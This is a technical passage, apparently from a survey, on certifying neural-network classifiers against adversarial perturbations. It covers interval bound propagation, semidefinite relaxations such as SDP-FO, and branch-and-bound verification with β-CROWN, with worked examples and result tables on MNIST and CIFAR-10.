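A well-behaved loss helps explain why interval training succeeds, but not why the resulting networks misclassify so many unaltered images. *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (Mao, Müller et al., 2023) studies this question using deep linear networks, which are chains of weight matrices with no ReLUs between them.

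Suppose such a network has two layers, W₁ and W₂, and every input can move by ε. The exact half-width of each output's range comes from |W₂W₁|, whereas interval propagation uses |W₂| |W₁|. Each entry of W₂W₁ adds up the contributions of all paths from one input to one output through the hidden neurons. In the exact calculation, positive and negative paths cancel before we take the absolute value. Interval propagation takes the absolute value first, so their sizes add up. Mao and colleagues define propagation tightness as

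τ = exact width / interval width.

It lies between 0 and 1. For a two-layer linear network, it equals 1 on every box if and only if no input-output pair has paths of opposite sign. This is a severe restriction. If no weight is zero and the network has d inputs and d outputs, we can freely choose the signs of only 2d − 1 of the d² entries in the overall matrix. With ten inputs and ten outputs, 19 signs are free, and they determine the other 81.

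Random starting weights are far from meeting this condition. The expected tightness τ of a two-layer network shrinks as one over the square root of its width, and is about 0.056 for 500 hidden neurons. Tightness also falls exponentially with depth. The starting weights that Shi and colleagues designed stop the intervals growing from layer to layer, but they leave τ unchanged, because multiplying all the weights by a constant changes both interval widths by the same factor.

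Mao and colleagues fix a ReLU network's on/off pattern at one image and compute the ratio for a very small box around that image. On a small MNIST network, this estimate differed from the exact value by at most 0.5% for radii up to 0.05.

Mao and colleagues then trained networks of 3 to 13 layers with intervals on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. Certified accuracy on the training images peaked at seven layers and then fell, although a deeper network should fit those images better. Tightness dropped up to seven layers and then rose, which they read as a sign of stronger regularisation. Widening the seven-layer network kept improving the fit, with diminishing returns. On test images, doubling the width raised certified accuracy only from 55.85% to 56.18% at 2/255, and lowered it from 34.17% to 33.98% at 8/255.

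Width matters because narrow layers make box bounds looser. If the data vary in only k directions, a linear layer with k neurons can compress each point and a second layer can restore it perfectly, but a box around the point comes out larger. For k = 100 and a much larger number of inputs, the formulas predict that the box grows on average by a factor of about 8 under the best possible box bound and about 64 under interval propagation.

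The next table relates tightness to accuracy on CIFAR-10 for one four-layer network trained in five ways. COLT uses no interval bounds, IBP-R uses them as a mild penalty, and SABR applies them to a smaller box inside the full one. Mao and colleagues took the accuracies for COLT and IBP-R from earlier publications.

| Training | Clean, 2/255 | τ | Certified | Clean, 8/255 | τ | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
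| Adversarial (PGD) | 81.2% | 0.001 | – | 69.3% | 0.007 | – |
| COLT | 78.4% | 0.009 | 60.7% | 51.7% | 0.057 | 26.7% |
| IBP-R | 78.2% | 0.033 | 62.0% | 51.4% | 0.124 | 27.9% |
| SABR | 75.6% | 0.182 | 57.7% | 48.2% | 0.950 | 31.2% |
| Intervals | 63.0% | 0.803 | 51.3% | 42.2% | 0.977 | 31.0% |

At both radii, clean accuracy falls as tightness rises. At 2/255, IBP-R has a tiny fraction of interval training's tightness, but its certified accuracy is ten points higher because a strong verifier can make up for loose intervals. At 8/255, however, the methods with high tightness have higher certified accuracy.

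### The example network, retrained

The margin from the first section, 2.5 − ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂), shows how the pressure for tight intervals removes information. The paths from x₂ through the first and second neurons have weights −1 and +1. When both neurons are on, these weights cancel and the margin is 2.5 − 2x₁. But interval propagation adds their absolute values, giving a half-width of 4 instead of the exact 2, so τ = 0.5.

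Now let training adjust a weight t that controls how strongly the two neurons respond to x₂:

m = 2.5 − ReLU(x₁ + t·x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − t·x₂).

For every t between 0 and 1, the true minimum over the box is 0.5. It occurs at x₁ = 1, where the two x₂ terms cancel. The interval bound is 0.5 − 2t, and the triangle relaxation gives 0.5 − t. The last column shows how much the margin falls when x₂ goes from 0 to 1 at x₁ = 0.

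| t | True minimum | Triangle bound | Interval bound | Effect of x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −1.5 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

Training on the interval bound lowers t. The proof succeeds once t is below 0.25, but the bound keeps improving until t = 0. The margin is then 2.5 − 2 ReLU(x₁), the single-neuron replacement from the first section, which ignores x₂. The worst case over this box has not improved. If the right label depends on x₂, the loss of accuracy comes entirely from making the network easier to prove robust.

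In practice, the ordinary part of the loss would push t back up wherever x₂ is useful, and training would end in a compromise. The triangle bound allows a better compromise because its proof succeeds for any t below 0.5.

### Does a suitable network exist?

At x₁ = 0 and t = 1, the two neurons compute |x₂|. No ReLU network can compute |x| in such a way that interval propagation gives the exact output range on every input box. *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (Baader, Müller and colleagues, 2023) cites this result from Mirman and co-workers. A different arrangement of neurons that computes the same function would therefore keep the information in x₂, but its intervals would still be inexact on some boxes.

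*Universal Approximation with Certified Networks* (2019) proves that, for any continuous function on a closed, bounded region and any error tolerance, some ReLU network approximates the function and has interval bounds that match the function's true range on every box to within that tolerance. *Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks* (2020) extends this result to a wider class of activations. These theorems guarantee that such a network exists, but they do not limit its size or provide a way to train it.

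Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021), in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*, proved a limit that seems to contradict this. They placed points on a line at distance 2 from each other, with alternating labels. With just three such points, no ReLU network of any shape lets interval propagation prove robustness for every box up to the size at which neighbouring boxes meet. For networks with one hidden layer, the problem persists even when the boxes stay apart. If each box has radius α < 1, interval propagation cannot prove any such network robust on ⌈2/α⌉ + 5 or more points (nine points at α = 0.5), even though one-hidden-layer networks that are robust on these points always exist.

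The positive and negative results are consistent because the approximation theorems allow a small error. If boxes with different labels are a fixed distance apart, the network's score can stay far enough from zero on each box that a small error in the bound does no harm. If the boxes can be arbitrarily close, the score has to cross zero between them, which leaves no margin for error in the bound.

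Mirman and colleagues' claim that their theorems explain the gap between certified and standard accuracy seems too strong for image benchmarks, which use a fixed radius. As long as the boxes around differently labelled images do not touch, a deep enough network with adequate interval bounds exists in principle, but it may be impractically large. The one-hidden-layer result also shows that requiring an interval proof can rule out networks that would otherwise classify the data robustly.

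Tighter relaxations let ReLU networks express more functions with exact bounds, but not all of them. Baader and colleagues proved that any piecewise linear function of one variable that only rises or only falls can be written as a ReLU network with exact interval bounds. With CROWN-style bounds or the triangle relaxation, the same is true of convex piecewise linear functions of one variable, such as |x|. With several variables, even the triangle relaxation fails on max(x, y). If a network computes it as y + ReLU(x − y), with x and y between 0 and 1, the triangle relaxation allows an output of 1.5 at x = y = 1, where the true value is 1. Baader and colleagues proved that no finite ReLU network for max(x, y) gives exact triangle bounds on every box. They suggest that training on tighter single-neuron bounds could give better networks if someone solved the optimisation problem, but that going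 much further may require bounds that treat several neurons together.

### Smoothing the loss so that tight bounds can train

If jagged losses are what holds tight relaxations back, smoothing them should reverse the ranking. Balauca and colleagues tested this by replacing the loss at one set of weights θ with its average over nearby weights:

L_σ(θ) = average of L(θ + noise), where the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ.

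The averaged loss provably has no jumps and has less sharp local minima. The effect is sensitive to σ. On one small network, σ = 10⁻⁶ left the CROWN loss jagged, 5 × 10⁻⁵ removed a bad local minimum, and 5 × 10⁻⁴ made the loss almost flat.

The average cannot be computed exactly, so its gradient was estimated in two ways. The first, PGPE, compares the loss at many pairs of randomly shifted weights, θ + noise and θ − noise, and does not require the gradient of the bound. The table shows certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 for the three-layer network, using the same complete verifier for every result.

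| Training bound | Ordinary, 2/255 | PGPE, 2/255 | Ordinary, 8/255 | PGPE, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 37.69% | 34.09% | 25.72% | 21.75% |
| CROWN-IBP | 35.75% | 37.51% | 22.66% | 21.40% |
| CROWN | 36.72% | 38.95% | 22.97% | 22.19% |

At 2/255 the ranking reverses, and CROWN with smoothing beats ordinary interval training by about 1.3 points. At 8/255 CROWN also ranks first among the smoothed runs, but only because interval training did much worse with smoothing. Ordinary interval training still beats smoothed CROWN by 3.5 points. PGPE changes more than the smoothness of the loss, because it explores only a few directions in weight space at a time and started from adversarially trained weights.

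The second method, RGS, is a cleaner test because it keeps the settings of ordinary training and averages the gradients at two randomly shifted sets of weights. It is up to 40 times faster than PGPE, but its average may not equal the smoothed gradient when the loss has jumps. On a five-layer network for CIFAR-10 at 2/255, CROWN with RGS reached 67.88% clean and 54.91% certified accuracy, compared with 54.92% and 45.36% for interval training.

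But smoothing accounts for only a small part of that difference. CROWN training without smoothing reached 65.43% clean and 53.16% certified accuracy on the same network, so the paradox was absent even without smoothing, at least for this network and radius. This fits Balauca and colleagues' expectation that tightness matters more in deeper networks, where the errors of loose bounds compound. It also agrees with Zhang and colleagues' choice to keep a linear bound throughout training at 2/255. The paradox seems to be mainly a problem of large radii, where smoothing has not solved it. Balauca and colleagues suspect that large radii need the stronger regularisation of interval bounds, and they leave open whether the loss surface has other defects.

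Interval training also needs less computation. CROWN was too computationally demanding for the seven-layer network that most recent work uses, which has about 17 million parameters compared with 281,000 in the five-layer one. Plain interval training on the larger network reached 55.99% certified accuracy, slightly more than CROWN with smoothing achieved on the smaller one.

### The price of robustness and the price of proof

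A certified network may lose clean accuracy because it has to be robust, or because it also has to be easy to verify. Adversarial training helps separate these two causes, since it trains a network to be robust without requiring a proof.

Gowal and colleagues' CIFAR-10 networks at 2/255 give the clearest comparison. Adversarial training did not reduce clean accuracy. The interval-trained network scored 14 points lower than the adversarially trained one on clean images and was slightly easier to attack, so the loss in accuracy came with provability but no visible gain in robustness.

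At 8/255, adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by 3.7 points, and interval training lowered it by a further 30. Here the interval-trained network resisted attacks better, so some of the 30-point loss may have been necessary for real robustness. Not all of it can have been, since the best published adversarially trained network beat the interval-trained one on both clean and attack accuracy. De Palma likewise says that certified training yields lower clean accuracy and empirical robustness than adversarial training.

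At small radii, much of the clean accuracy lost in certified training is due to interval bounds in particular. In Mao and colleagues' comparison at 2/255, interval training scored 18 points below adversarial training on clean images, while COLT and IBP-R scored only about 3 points below it and still certified more than 60% of images. At 8/255, COLT and IBP-R scored almost 18 points below adversarial training and certified less than 28%. Robustness itself also reduces accuracy more at the larger radius. Even without any proof, the adversarially trained network lost 12 points of clean accuracy when the training radius rose from 2/255 to 8/255.

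These estimates all use attack accuracy in place of true robust accuracy, which may be lower. Jovanović and colleagues adversarially trained an MNIST network that had 98.2% clean accuracy and 91.0% attack accuracy at ε = 0.3, but the best of their five relaxations certified only 11.9% of the images. Measuring how much of the 79-point gap is real robustness would require running a stronger verifier on the same weights.

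## A semidefinite verifier for networks not trained to be verified, 2020

Most fast verifiers only approximated the solution to a linear-programming (LP) relaxation. Salman and colleagues found that solving it exactly, the obvious way to build a stronger verifier, would not be enough. They trained a small MNIST network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons in several ways and certified each version by three methods: Wong and Kolter's quick LP bound, the exact optimum of the LP, and a mixed-integer solver with up to an hour per problem. The table gives results for two of these networks at ε = 0.1, with the published error rates converted to accuracies.

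| Training | Clean | Attack | Quick LP bound | Best LP bound | Exact solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 96.7% | 84.1% | 28.7% | 38.4% | 65.6% |
| On an LP bound | 95.9% | 86.6% | 81.7% | 82.8% | 85.6% |

On the adversarially trained network, the best LP bound certified about ten percentage points more than the quick one, but certified accuracy was still 46 points below attack accuracy. The exact solver closed more than half of that gap before it ran out of time, so most of the gap came from the relaxation, not from undiscovered attacks. On the LP-trained network, all three methods came within five points of attack accuracy.

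Salman and colleagues also proved that, for ReLU networks, the dual of the original verification problem gives the same bound as the dual of the relaxed problem, even though the original problem keeps the ReLUs exact. Dvijotham and co-workers had used the dual of the original problem. To get a tighter bound, a verifier has to stop treating each neuron separately, and Salman and colleagues list semidefinite programming as one way to do this.

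### Writing a ReLU with products

Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples*, start from an exact description of the ReLU. The output a equals max(0, z) exactly when

a ≥ 0, a ≥ z, and a(a − z) = 0.

The equation makes a equal to either 0 or z, and the two inequalities make it the larger of the two. An input's range can also be written as a quadratic constraint, because x lies between l and u exactly when (x − l)(x − u) ≤ 0. Verification then becomes a problem with linear and quadratic constraints, with no relaxation so far.

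To relax it, put the number 1, the pixel values and all the neuron outputs into one long vector v, and let P = vvᵀ be the table of their pairwise products. Every constraint above is linear in the entries of P, but requiring P to come from a single vector v makes the problem difficult. The semidefinite relaxation drops this requirement and requires only that P be positive semidefinite, meaning that wᵀPw ≥ 0 for every vector w. Any table of the form vvᵀ meets this condition, since wᵀvvᵀw is the square of w·v, so the relaxation includes every state that the network can reach. It also includes tables that no single input produces. A semidefinite program (SDP) optimises a linear function over such matrices, and it is convex, so a solver can find its optimum without getting stuck at a merely local one.

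For a single neuron, the semidefinite relaxation is no tighter than the triangle. Suppose a ReLU is applied directly to an input z between l and u, with l < 0 < u. At z = 0, the triangle allows outputs up to −ul/(u − l), and the semidefinite relaxation allows outputs up to ½√(−ul). These bounds are equal when l = −u, and otherwise the triangle is tighter. The semidefinite relaxation has an advantage when several neurons share inputs, because the condition on P links all their products, whereas the LP allows each neuron to take its worst value independently for a given input.

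Raghunathan and colleagues proved that this advantage can grow with the size of the network. They considered a network with d inputs between −1 and 1 and a hidden layer of m neurons with random weights of +1 or −1, and bounded the largest possible sum of the hidden outputs. The LP bound on this sum is at least md/2. With high probability, the SDP bound is at most a constant times m√d + d√m. When m = d, this grows more slowly than the LP bound by a factor of √d.

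The experiments used three fully connected MNIST networks at ε = 0.1. On a network with three hidden layers that had only adversarial training, the SDP certified 82% of 1,000 test images, and the LP certified none. That network's accuracy under PGD attack was 91%. Even on a network trained on Wong and Kolter's LP bound, the SDP certified slightly more images than the LP, 80% compared with 78%.

The margin remaining after the PGD attack averaged 1.2 on images the SDP could not certify and 4.5 on those it could. This gap suggests that a stronger attack would have broken some of the uncertified images.

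The SDP took about 25 minutes per image on a four-core processor, compared with five for the LP. The method also applies in principle to convolutional networks, but solvers at the time could not handle problems that large.

### The example network

The LP bound failed on the margin from the first section,

m = 2.5 − ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂), with x₁ and x₂ between −1 and 1.

Raghunathan and colleagues use the same pair of neurons to illustrate how their relaxation reasons about neurons jointly, and its bound is simple enough to work out by hand. Call the two outputs a₁ and a₂. The quadratic ReLU constraints are

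a₁² = a₁(x₁ + x₂) and a₂² = a₂(x₁ − x₂).

Add them, and write s = a₁ + a₂ and d = a₁ − a₂. The left side becomes (s² + d²)/2 and the right side becomes x₁s + x₂d. Doubling and completing the squares gives

(s − x₁)² + (d − x₂)² = x₁² + x₂² ≤ 2.

So s can exceed x₁ by at most √2, and s ≤ 1 + √2. The margin is therefore at least 2.5 − (1 + √2), or about 0.09. This proves that the network is robust, which the LP bound of −0.5 could not do.

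The argument uses nothing but sums and products, so it also holds inside the relaxation. There, each variable becomes a vector, each product becomes a dot product, and the value of a variable is its dot product with a unit vector that stands for the number 1. The following vectors satisfy all the constraints and reach 1 + √2 exactly, so no smaller bound is available from this relaxation:

- the number 1 and x₁ are both (1, 0), and x₂ is (0, 1);
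- a₁ is ((1 + √2)/2, ½), and a₂ is ((1 + √2)/2, −½).

The first coordinates give x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0 and an output of about 1.21 from each neuron. The true outputs at that input are 1, and the triangle relaxation allows 1.5. The remaining error arises because the semidefinite relaxation allows x₂ to be 0 while its square is 1, which is impossible for any single input.

The true minimum margin is 0.5, so the SDP bound is not exact either. The inequalities from *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* give 0.5 here, as shown in the first section, so an SDP does not always give the tightest bound.

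### A bound that holds at every step

General-purpose SDP solvers use interior-point methods, which work with the whole matrix P and solve a large system of equations at each step. For a network of n neurons, P has about n² entries, and solving the system takes memory proportional to n⁴ and time proportional to n⁶. Dathathri and colleagues estimate that a network with 10,000 neurons would need roughly 10 petabytes of memory. Their method, SDP-FO ("FO" stands for "first-order"), avoids this by searching for a bound directly, without computing P.

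Let φ be the margin over one wrong class with its sign flipped, so that a proof needs an upper limit on φ below zero. Let x now contain all N pixel values and neuron outputs. Write every constraint in the form h(x) ≥ 0. For a ReLU these are a ≥ 0, a − z ≥ 0 and a(z − a) ≥ 0, where the last one is enough because the first two already rule out a positive value. For a range the constraint is (u − x)(x − l) ≥ 0. Then give each constraint a multiplier λₖ ≥ 0 and form the Lagrangian:

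L(x, λ) = φ(x) + Σ λₖ hₖ(x).

When the network processes an allowed image, every hₖ is at least zero, so L is at least φ. Any upper limit on L is therefore an upper limit on φ.

The example network shows what the multipliers do. There we need an upper limit on a₁ + a₂. Choose a multiplier of 0.8 for each of the two ReLU products, 0.8 for 1 − x₁² ≥ 0 and 0.4 for 1 − x₂² ≥ 0, and leave out the other constraints. Collecting terms gives

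L = 2.45 − 0.8(x₁ − s/2)² − 0.2(s − 2.5)² − 0.4(d − x₂)².

The squares can only reduce L, so a₁ + a₂ ≤ 2.45 and the margin is at least 0.05. These round multipliers are enough to prove robustness, but the best ones, about 0.71, 0.85 and 0.35, tighten the bound to 1 + √2.

In a large network nobody can complete the squares by hand, and an eigenvalue calculation does the same job. Dathathri and colleagues first compute a range for every neuron with a quick method such as intervals or CROWN, then rescale so that each entry of x lies between −1 and 1. L has no powers higher than two, so

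L = c + gᵀx + ½ xᵀHx,

where the number c, the vector g and the matrix H depend on λ. Let y be the vector x with a 1 placed in front, and let M be the matrix with 0 in its top left corner, g along the rest of the first row and column, and H in the remaining block. Then L = c + ½ yᵀMy.

No entry of y exceeds 1 in size, so κᵢ(1 − yᵢ²) ≥ 0 for any further multipliers κᵢ ≥ 0. Adding these terms gives

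L ≤ c + ½ [ Σ κᵢ − yᵀ(diag(κ) − M)y ],

where diag(κ) is the matrix with the κᵢ on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. If diag(κ) − M has no negative eigenvalue, the last term can only lower the total, and we can drop it. If its smallest eigenvalue is negative, call it −δ. The term yᵀ(diag(κ) − M)y is then at least −δ times the squared length of y, which is at most N + 1. With δ = 0 in the case without negative eigenvalues, both cases give

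φ ≤ c(λ) + ½ Σ (κᵢ + δ), summed over all N + 1 entries.

SDP-FO minimises this function. Its value is a valid bound for any non-negative λ and κ, even before the search converges, so the solver can stop as soon as the bound falls below zero. The only constraints are that the multipliers be non-negative, which the solver can enforce by setting negative ones to zero. The usual dual problem requires diag(κ) − M to stay positive semidefinite, which takes far more computation to enforce. Given the same neuron ranges, the function's minimum equals the optimum of Raghunathan and colleagues' SDP, so the reformulation adds no looseness.

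### Eigenvalues from forward and backward passes

Each step of the search requires the smallest eigenvalue of diag(κ) − M and a corresponding eigenvector v. The Lanczos algorithm approximates both by repeatedly multiplying the matrix by a vector, without writing out the matrix. These products are easy to compute because the Lagrangian consists of passes through the network's layers and a few element-by-element operations. The Lagrangian's gradient at x = 0 is g, and differentiating again in the direction of a vector gives the product of H with that vector. Standard machine-learning software does this automatically, with about twice the computation of an ordinary forward and backward pass.

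The solver then holds v fixed, differentiates the bound with respect to λ and κ, and moves the multipliers a small step against the gradient. Dathathri and colleagues took up to 15,000 such steps on fully connected networks and up to 150,000 on CIFAR-10 networks. They started from λ = 0 and a matching κ, where the formula gives the same bound as the neuron ranges alone.

In theory the κᵢ for the neurons are unnecessary, because the other constraints already include the ranges, and some optimal solution sets all of these κᵢ to zero. In practice they make the search more stable. Without them, any small negative eigenvalue adds N + 1 times its size to the sum, which makes the bound jump upwards.

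The verifier's memory use is proportional to the number of neurons, n, times the number of Lanczos iterations, and about 200 iterations were enough. For a fixed number of iterations, memory use is O(n), compared with O(n⁴) for interior-point methods.

Lanczos cannot provide the final certificate because it approaches the smallest eigenvalue from above, so stopping early makes δ too small and the bound too optimistic. Dathathri and colleagues therefore recompute the bound at the end with a full eigendecomposition. On one of their convolutional networks this took five minutes, compared with about 0.1 seconds for Lanczos. The two bounds differed by 0.14 on average, while the average gap between the certified bound and the best attack was 0.60. The correction is small, but it can change whether an image is certified if its bound is close to the threshold.

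The final check does not scale as well as the search because a full eigendecomposition normally needs the whole matrix in memory. For 10,000 neurons the matrix has 100 million entries, which an ordinary computer can hold. For much larger networks, Dathathri and colleagues acknowledge that even one eigendecomposition may be infeasible, and suggest replacing it with Lanczos error bounds that hold with high probability.

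### What SDP-FO certified

The main tests used two convolutional architectures, CNN-A (about 200,000 parameters and 10,000 neurons) and CNN-B (about 2 million parameters and 20,000 neurons). This was roughly ten times larger than any network that earlier researchers had verified without training it for the purpose, though still tiny by the standards of the time. "Adv" marks adversarial training, and "Mix" marks training on an equal mixture of adversarial and ordinary loss. A final "4" means a training radius of 4.4/255, twice the usual 2.2/255. All results are for the same 500 test images, at ε = 0.1 on MNIST and ε = 2/255 on CIFAR-10.

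| Test set | Network | Clean | Attack | SDP-FO | LP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | CNN-A-Adv | 99.1% | 95.2% | 87.8% | 0.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | CNN-A-Mix | 74.2% | 53.0% | 39.6% | 5.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | CNN-B-Adv | 80.3% | 64.0% | 32.8% | 2.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | CNN-A-Mix-4 | 67.8% | 55.6% | 47.8% | 26.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | CNN-B-Adv-4 | 72.0% | 62.0% | 46.0% | 20.4% |
| MNIST | MLP-LP (trained for LP verification) | 92.8% | 81.2% | 80.2% | 79.4% |

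On the MNIST network CNN-A-Adv, the LP left 94.8% of images undecided, while SDP-FO left 7.4%. The network was robust on nearly all of the images the LP could not decide, even though it had not been trained to make this provable.

MLP-LP is the fully connected network from the first section that was trained on an LP bound. A much tighter relaxation gains only 0.8 points on it, because training had already removed most of what the LP handles badly. Raghunathan and colleagues explain that the triangle relaxation is exact for a neuron that stays on or stays off, and that on a typical image only about 20% of the hidden neurons in their LP-trained network could switch. In a network they had trained on a different bound, 75% could switch, and the LP certified only 3% of images.

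The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks are harder for SDP-FO to verify. CNN-B-Adv has higher clean and attack accuracy than CNN-A-Mix, yet SDP-FO certifies fewer images on it and leaves 31.2% of images undecided, compared with 13.4% for CNN-A-Mix.

Doubling the training radius made the networks easier to verify. For CNN-B, it raised certified accuracy from 32.8% to 46.0%, but lowered accuracy under attack by two points and clean accuracy by eight. In a smaller supplementary test of CNN-A with purely adversarial training at this radius, the LP certified 38.9% of images and SDP-FO 40.0%, but clean accuracy fell to 56.4%. Dathathri and colleagues count these networks as verification-agnostic because their training loss included no verification bound. But the larger radius had some of the same effects as certified training, including lower clean accuracy.

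Certified training still gave higher certified accuracy. At ε = 2/255, CNN-B-Adv-4 had nearly the same clean accuracy as Zhang and colleagues' CROWN-IBP network, but its certified accuracy was eight points lower. On MNIST at ε = 0.1, CNN-A-Adv had 0.2 points more clean accuracy than Gowal and colleagues' interval-trained network, but its certified accuracy was ten points lower. The networks differ in architecture and size, and the SDP-FO figures come from only 500 images, but the gaps in certified accuracy are too large for the small sample alone to explain.

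Verification also took a lot of computation. The longest runs took about 15 minutes on one graphics card for a fully connected network and three hours for a convolutional one, although most finished sooner.

### Where the improvement came from

Dathathri and colleagues ran SDP-FO and an interior-point solver on ten MNIST images, using the same small, adversarially trained network that Raghunathan and colleagues had tested. Comparing the two solvers separates SDP-FO's errors from those of the relaxation. The SDP-FO bound was on average 0.10 above the true SDP optimum, and that optimum was 0.80 above the largest violation an attack found. A better optimiser would therefore have helped little on this network.

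With neuron ranges from interval arithmetic, as in the 2018 work, SDP-FO certified 83.0% of images, close to the interior-point solver's 82%. With better ranges from CROWN, it certified 91.2%, about two points below the accuracy under attack. Most of the gain over the 2018 result on small networks therefore came from CROWN, while the new solver made the relaxation usable on larger ones.

SDP-FO also beat the exact solver on the adversarially trained network from the start of this section, certifying 79.2% of the 500 images. Dathathri and colleagues list the exact solver's score as 34.4%, but this appears to be the 34.37% error rate from Salman and colleagues, copied without conversion. The certified accuracy should be 65.6%, so the lead is about 14 points, not 45. The result is still notable because SDP-FO is an incomplete verifier and the exact solver is a complete one, although the exact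 solver often could not finish within an hour.

### An autoencoder

Because SDP-FO works with quadratic expressions, it can also prove properties that cannot be expressed directly in an LP. Dathathri and colleagues tested this on a variational autoencoder, which compresses an image into a short code and then reconstructs the image from the code. They asked whether the decoded digit stays close to the original when each number in the code changes by up to a chosen multiple of its standard deviation. They counted the two images as close if the squared distance between them was below 40.97, the median squared distance from an MNIST digit to the nearest digit of another class.

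The decoder had about 10,000 neurons and had not been trained to be verifiable. In tests on 100 digits, interval bounds proved the property for half of them at a radius of about 0.01 standard deviations, while SDP-FO did so at about 0.5. Up to 0.1 standard deviations, SDP-FO certified nearly the same share of digits as survived a PGD attack. This supports the first section's case for verifying generators, but the test covered only the decoder, not a classifier attached to it.

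### Larger and deeper networks

SDP-FO's linear memory use would in principle let it handle very large networks, but its bounds loosen as networks grow. Dathathri and colleagues found a wider gap on CNN-B than on CNN-A, and report that it widened further in preliminary tests on larger networks. They conclude that progress needs a better relaxation or optimiser, and that more memory alone would not be enough.

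The SDP can also become harder to solve as networks get deeper, and the convolutional networks above have only three layers of ReLUs. In *Interior-Point Vanishing Problem in Semidefinite Relaxations for Neural Network Verification*, Ueda, Kobayashi and colleagues (2025) trained fully connected MNIST networks with 20 neurons per layer and between 2 and 16 layers, then tried to solve the original SDP with an interior-point method. The method solved 98% of the problems at eight layers, 14% at ten and none at twelve, even though a network with twelve such layers has only 240 hidden neurons.

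Interior-point methods need a strictly feasible solution, here a matrix P that meets all the constraints and has only positive eigenvalues. To measure the margin by which P could satisfy the eigenvalue condition, Ueda and colleagues computed the largest possible value of its smallest eigenvalue, using images shrunk to 5 × 5 pixels and 512-bit arithmetic. On MNIST, this value averaged about 2 × 10⁻⁵ at two layers and 4 × 10⁻⁹ at eight, and was zero to within numerical error at ten. They call this interior-point vanishing. It also appeared in networks from earlier verification papers, whether trained normally, adversarially or with an LP bound.

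One cause is a neuron that is off for every allowed image. If its computed upper limit is zero, the constraints force the diagonal entry of P that holds its squared output to be zero. A positive semidefinite matrix with a zero on its diagonal has a zero eigenvalue, so a single such neuron is enough. But Ueda and colleagues removed every neuron with a computed upper limit of zero before solving, so these neurons cannot by themselves explain the failures. They also proved that a neuron with very small incoming weights and bias limits how large the smallest eigenvalue can be, and that this limit depends on the weights of the earlier layers.

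Ueda and colleagues tried five remedies. The most effective was to delete the range constraints on the hidden neurons and keep only those on the input. The solver then finished every problem for twelve-layer networks and 66% of those for sixteen-layer networks. On the problems that all the methods could solve, the bound became only slightly looser. Ueda and colleagues conclude that these constraints were carried over from LP methods into later verifiers without good reason.

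This is hard to reconcile with the earlier experiments. When Raghunathan and colleagues removed the same constraints, their SDP failed to certify more than 90% of images, and tighter ranges raised SDP-FO from 83.0% to 91.2%. The results may differ because the 2025 tests used much narrower networks, or because they used a different measure. Ueda and colleagues compared the values of the bounds and did not report how many images each version certified. When the margin is close to zero, even a slightly looser bound can fail to certify an image.

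They did not test SDP-FO, because a first-order method cannot show whether a strictly feasible solution exists, but they expect such methods to have even more trouble when there is none. The lack of a strictly feasible solution could not make SDP-FO produce a false proof, since its bound holds for any non-negative multipliers, but it could keep SDP-FO from finding good multipliers and so leave robust images uncertified.

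## The same networks verified by branch and bound

SDP-FO can take hours on one tight relaxation of the whole problem. Branch and bound uses a looser relaxation that takes a fraction of a second and applies it, often thousands of times, to smaller and smaller parts of the problem.

The verifier chooses an unstable neuron and creates two subproblems, one with the neuron on and one with it off. In each, that neuron is linear and needs no relaxation, so the bound tends to improve. A subproblem with a bound above zero is verified. The verifier splits each of the others at another unstable neuron, and continues until it has verified every subproblem, finds a real violation or runs out of time.

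### The split tree of the example network

The LP bound failed on the example margin,

m = 2.5 − ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂), with x₁ and x₂ between −1 and 1.

The lower bound was −0.5, although the true minimum is 0.5. We then split the first neuron, with z₁ = x₁ + x₂ and z₂ = x₁ − x₂.

- If z₁ ≤ 0, the first ReLU outputs zero and m = 2.5 − ReLU(z₂). Since z₂ is at most 2, the margin is at least 0.5, and this side is finished.
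- If z₁ ≥ 0, the first ReLU copies its input, but the second neuron is still unstable. The triangle relaxation limits its output to z₂/2 + 1, so m ≥ 1.5 − 1.5x₁ − 0.5x₂. This falls to −0.5 at x₁ = x₂ = 1.

The bound for the whole problem is the lowest bound among its parts, so the first split has not improved it. Branch and bound then splits the second neuron, but only on the unfinished side.

- If z₁ ≥ 0 and z₂ ≤ 0, then m = 2.5 − x₁ − x₂, which is at least 0.5.
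- If z₁ ≥ 0 and z₂ ≥ 0, then m = 2.5 − 2x₁, which is again at least 0.5.

The three parts cover the square and each has a bound of 0.5, so the proof is complete. The verifier did not need to split the second neuron on the side where the first is off. In a larger network, finishing a subproblem while k neurons are still unstable avoids checking up to 2ᵏ on/off patterns separately.

The last part also shows why the verifier has to keep linear expressions. Interval propagation would treat the two outputs as unrelated numbers between 0 and 2 and return −1.5, even though neither neuron still needs a relaxation.

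### How β-CROWN bounds each subproblem

β-CROWN, the method of Wang and colleagues, works backwards from the margin, which is a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's outputs. Like CROWN, it replaces each unstable ReLU with a straight line. Where the output has a negative weight, the line is the upper side of the triangle. Where the weight is positive, the bound needs a lower limit on the output, and the line is a = αz for some α between 0 and 1. Substituting the weighted sums that feed the layer gives a linear expression in the previous layer's outputs. Repeating this down to the pixels gives

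m ≥ c + Σ wᵢxᵢ,

and the smallest value of the right-hand side over a box with centre x̂ and radius ε is c + Σ wᵢx̂ᵢ − ε Σ |wᵢ|.

Plain CROWN sets each α to 0 or 1 by a fixed rule. Every value in between is also valid, so β-CROWN improves these slopes by gradient ascent on the bound.

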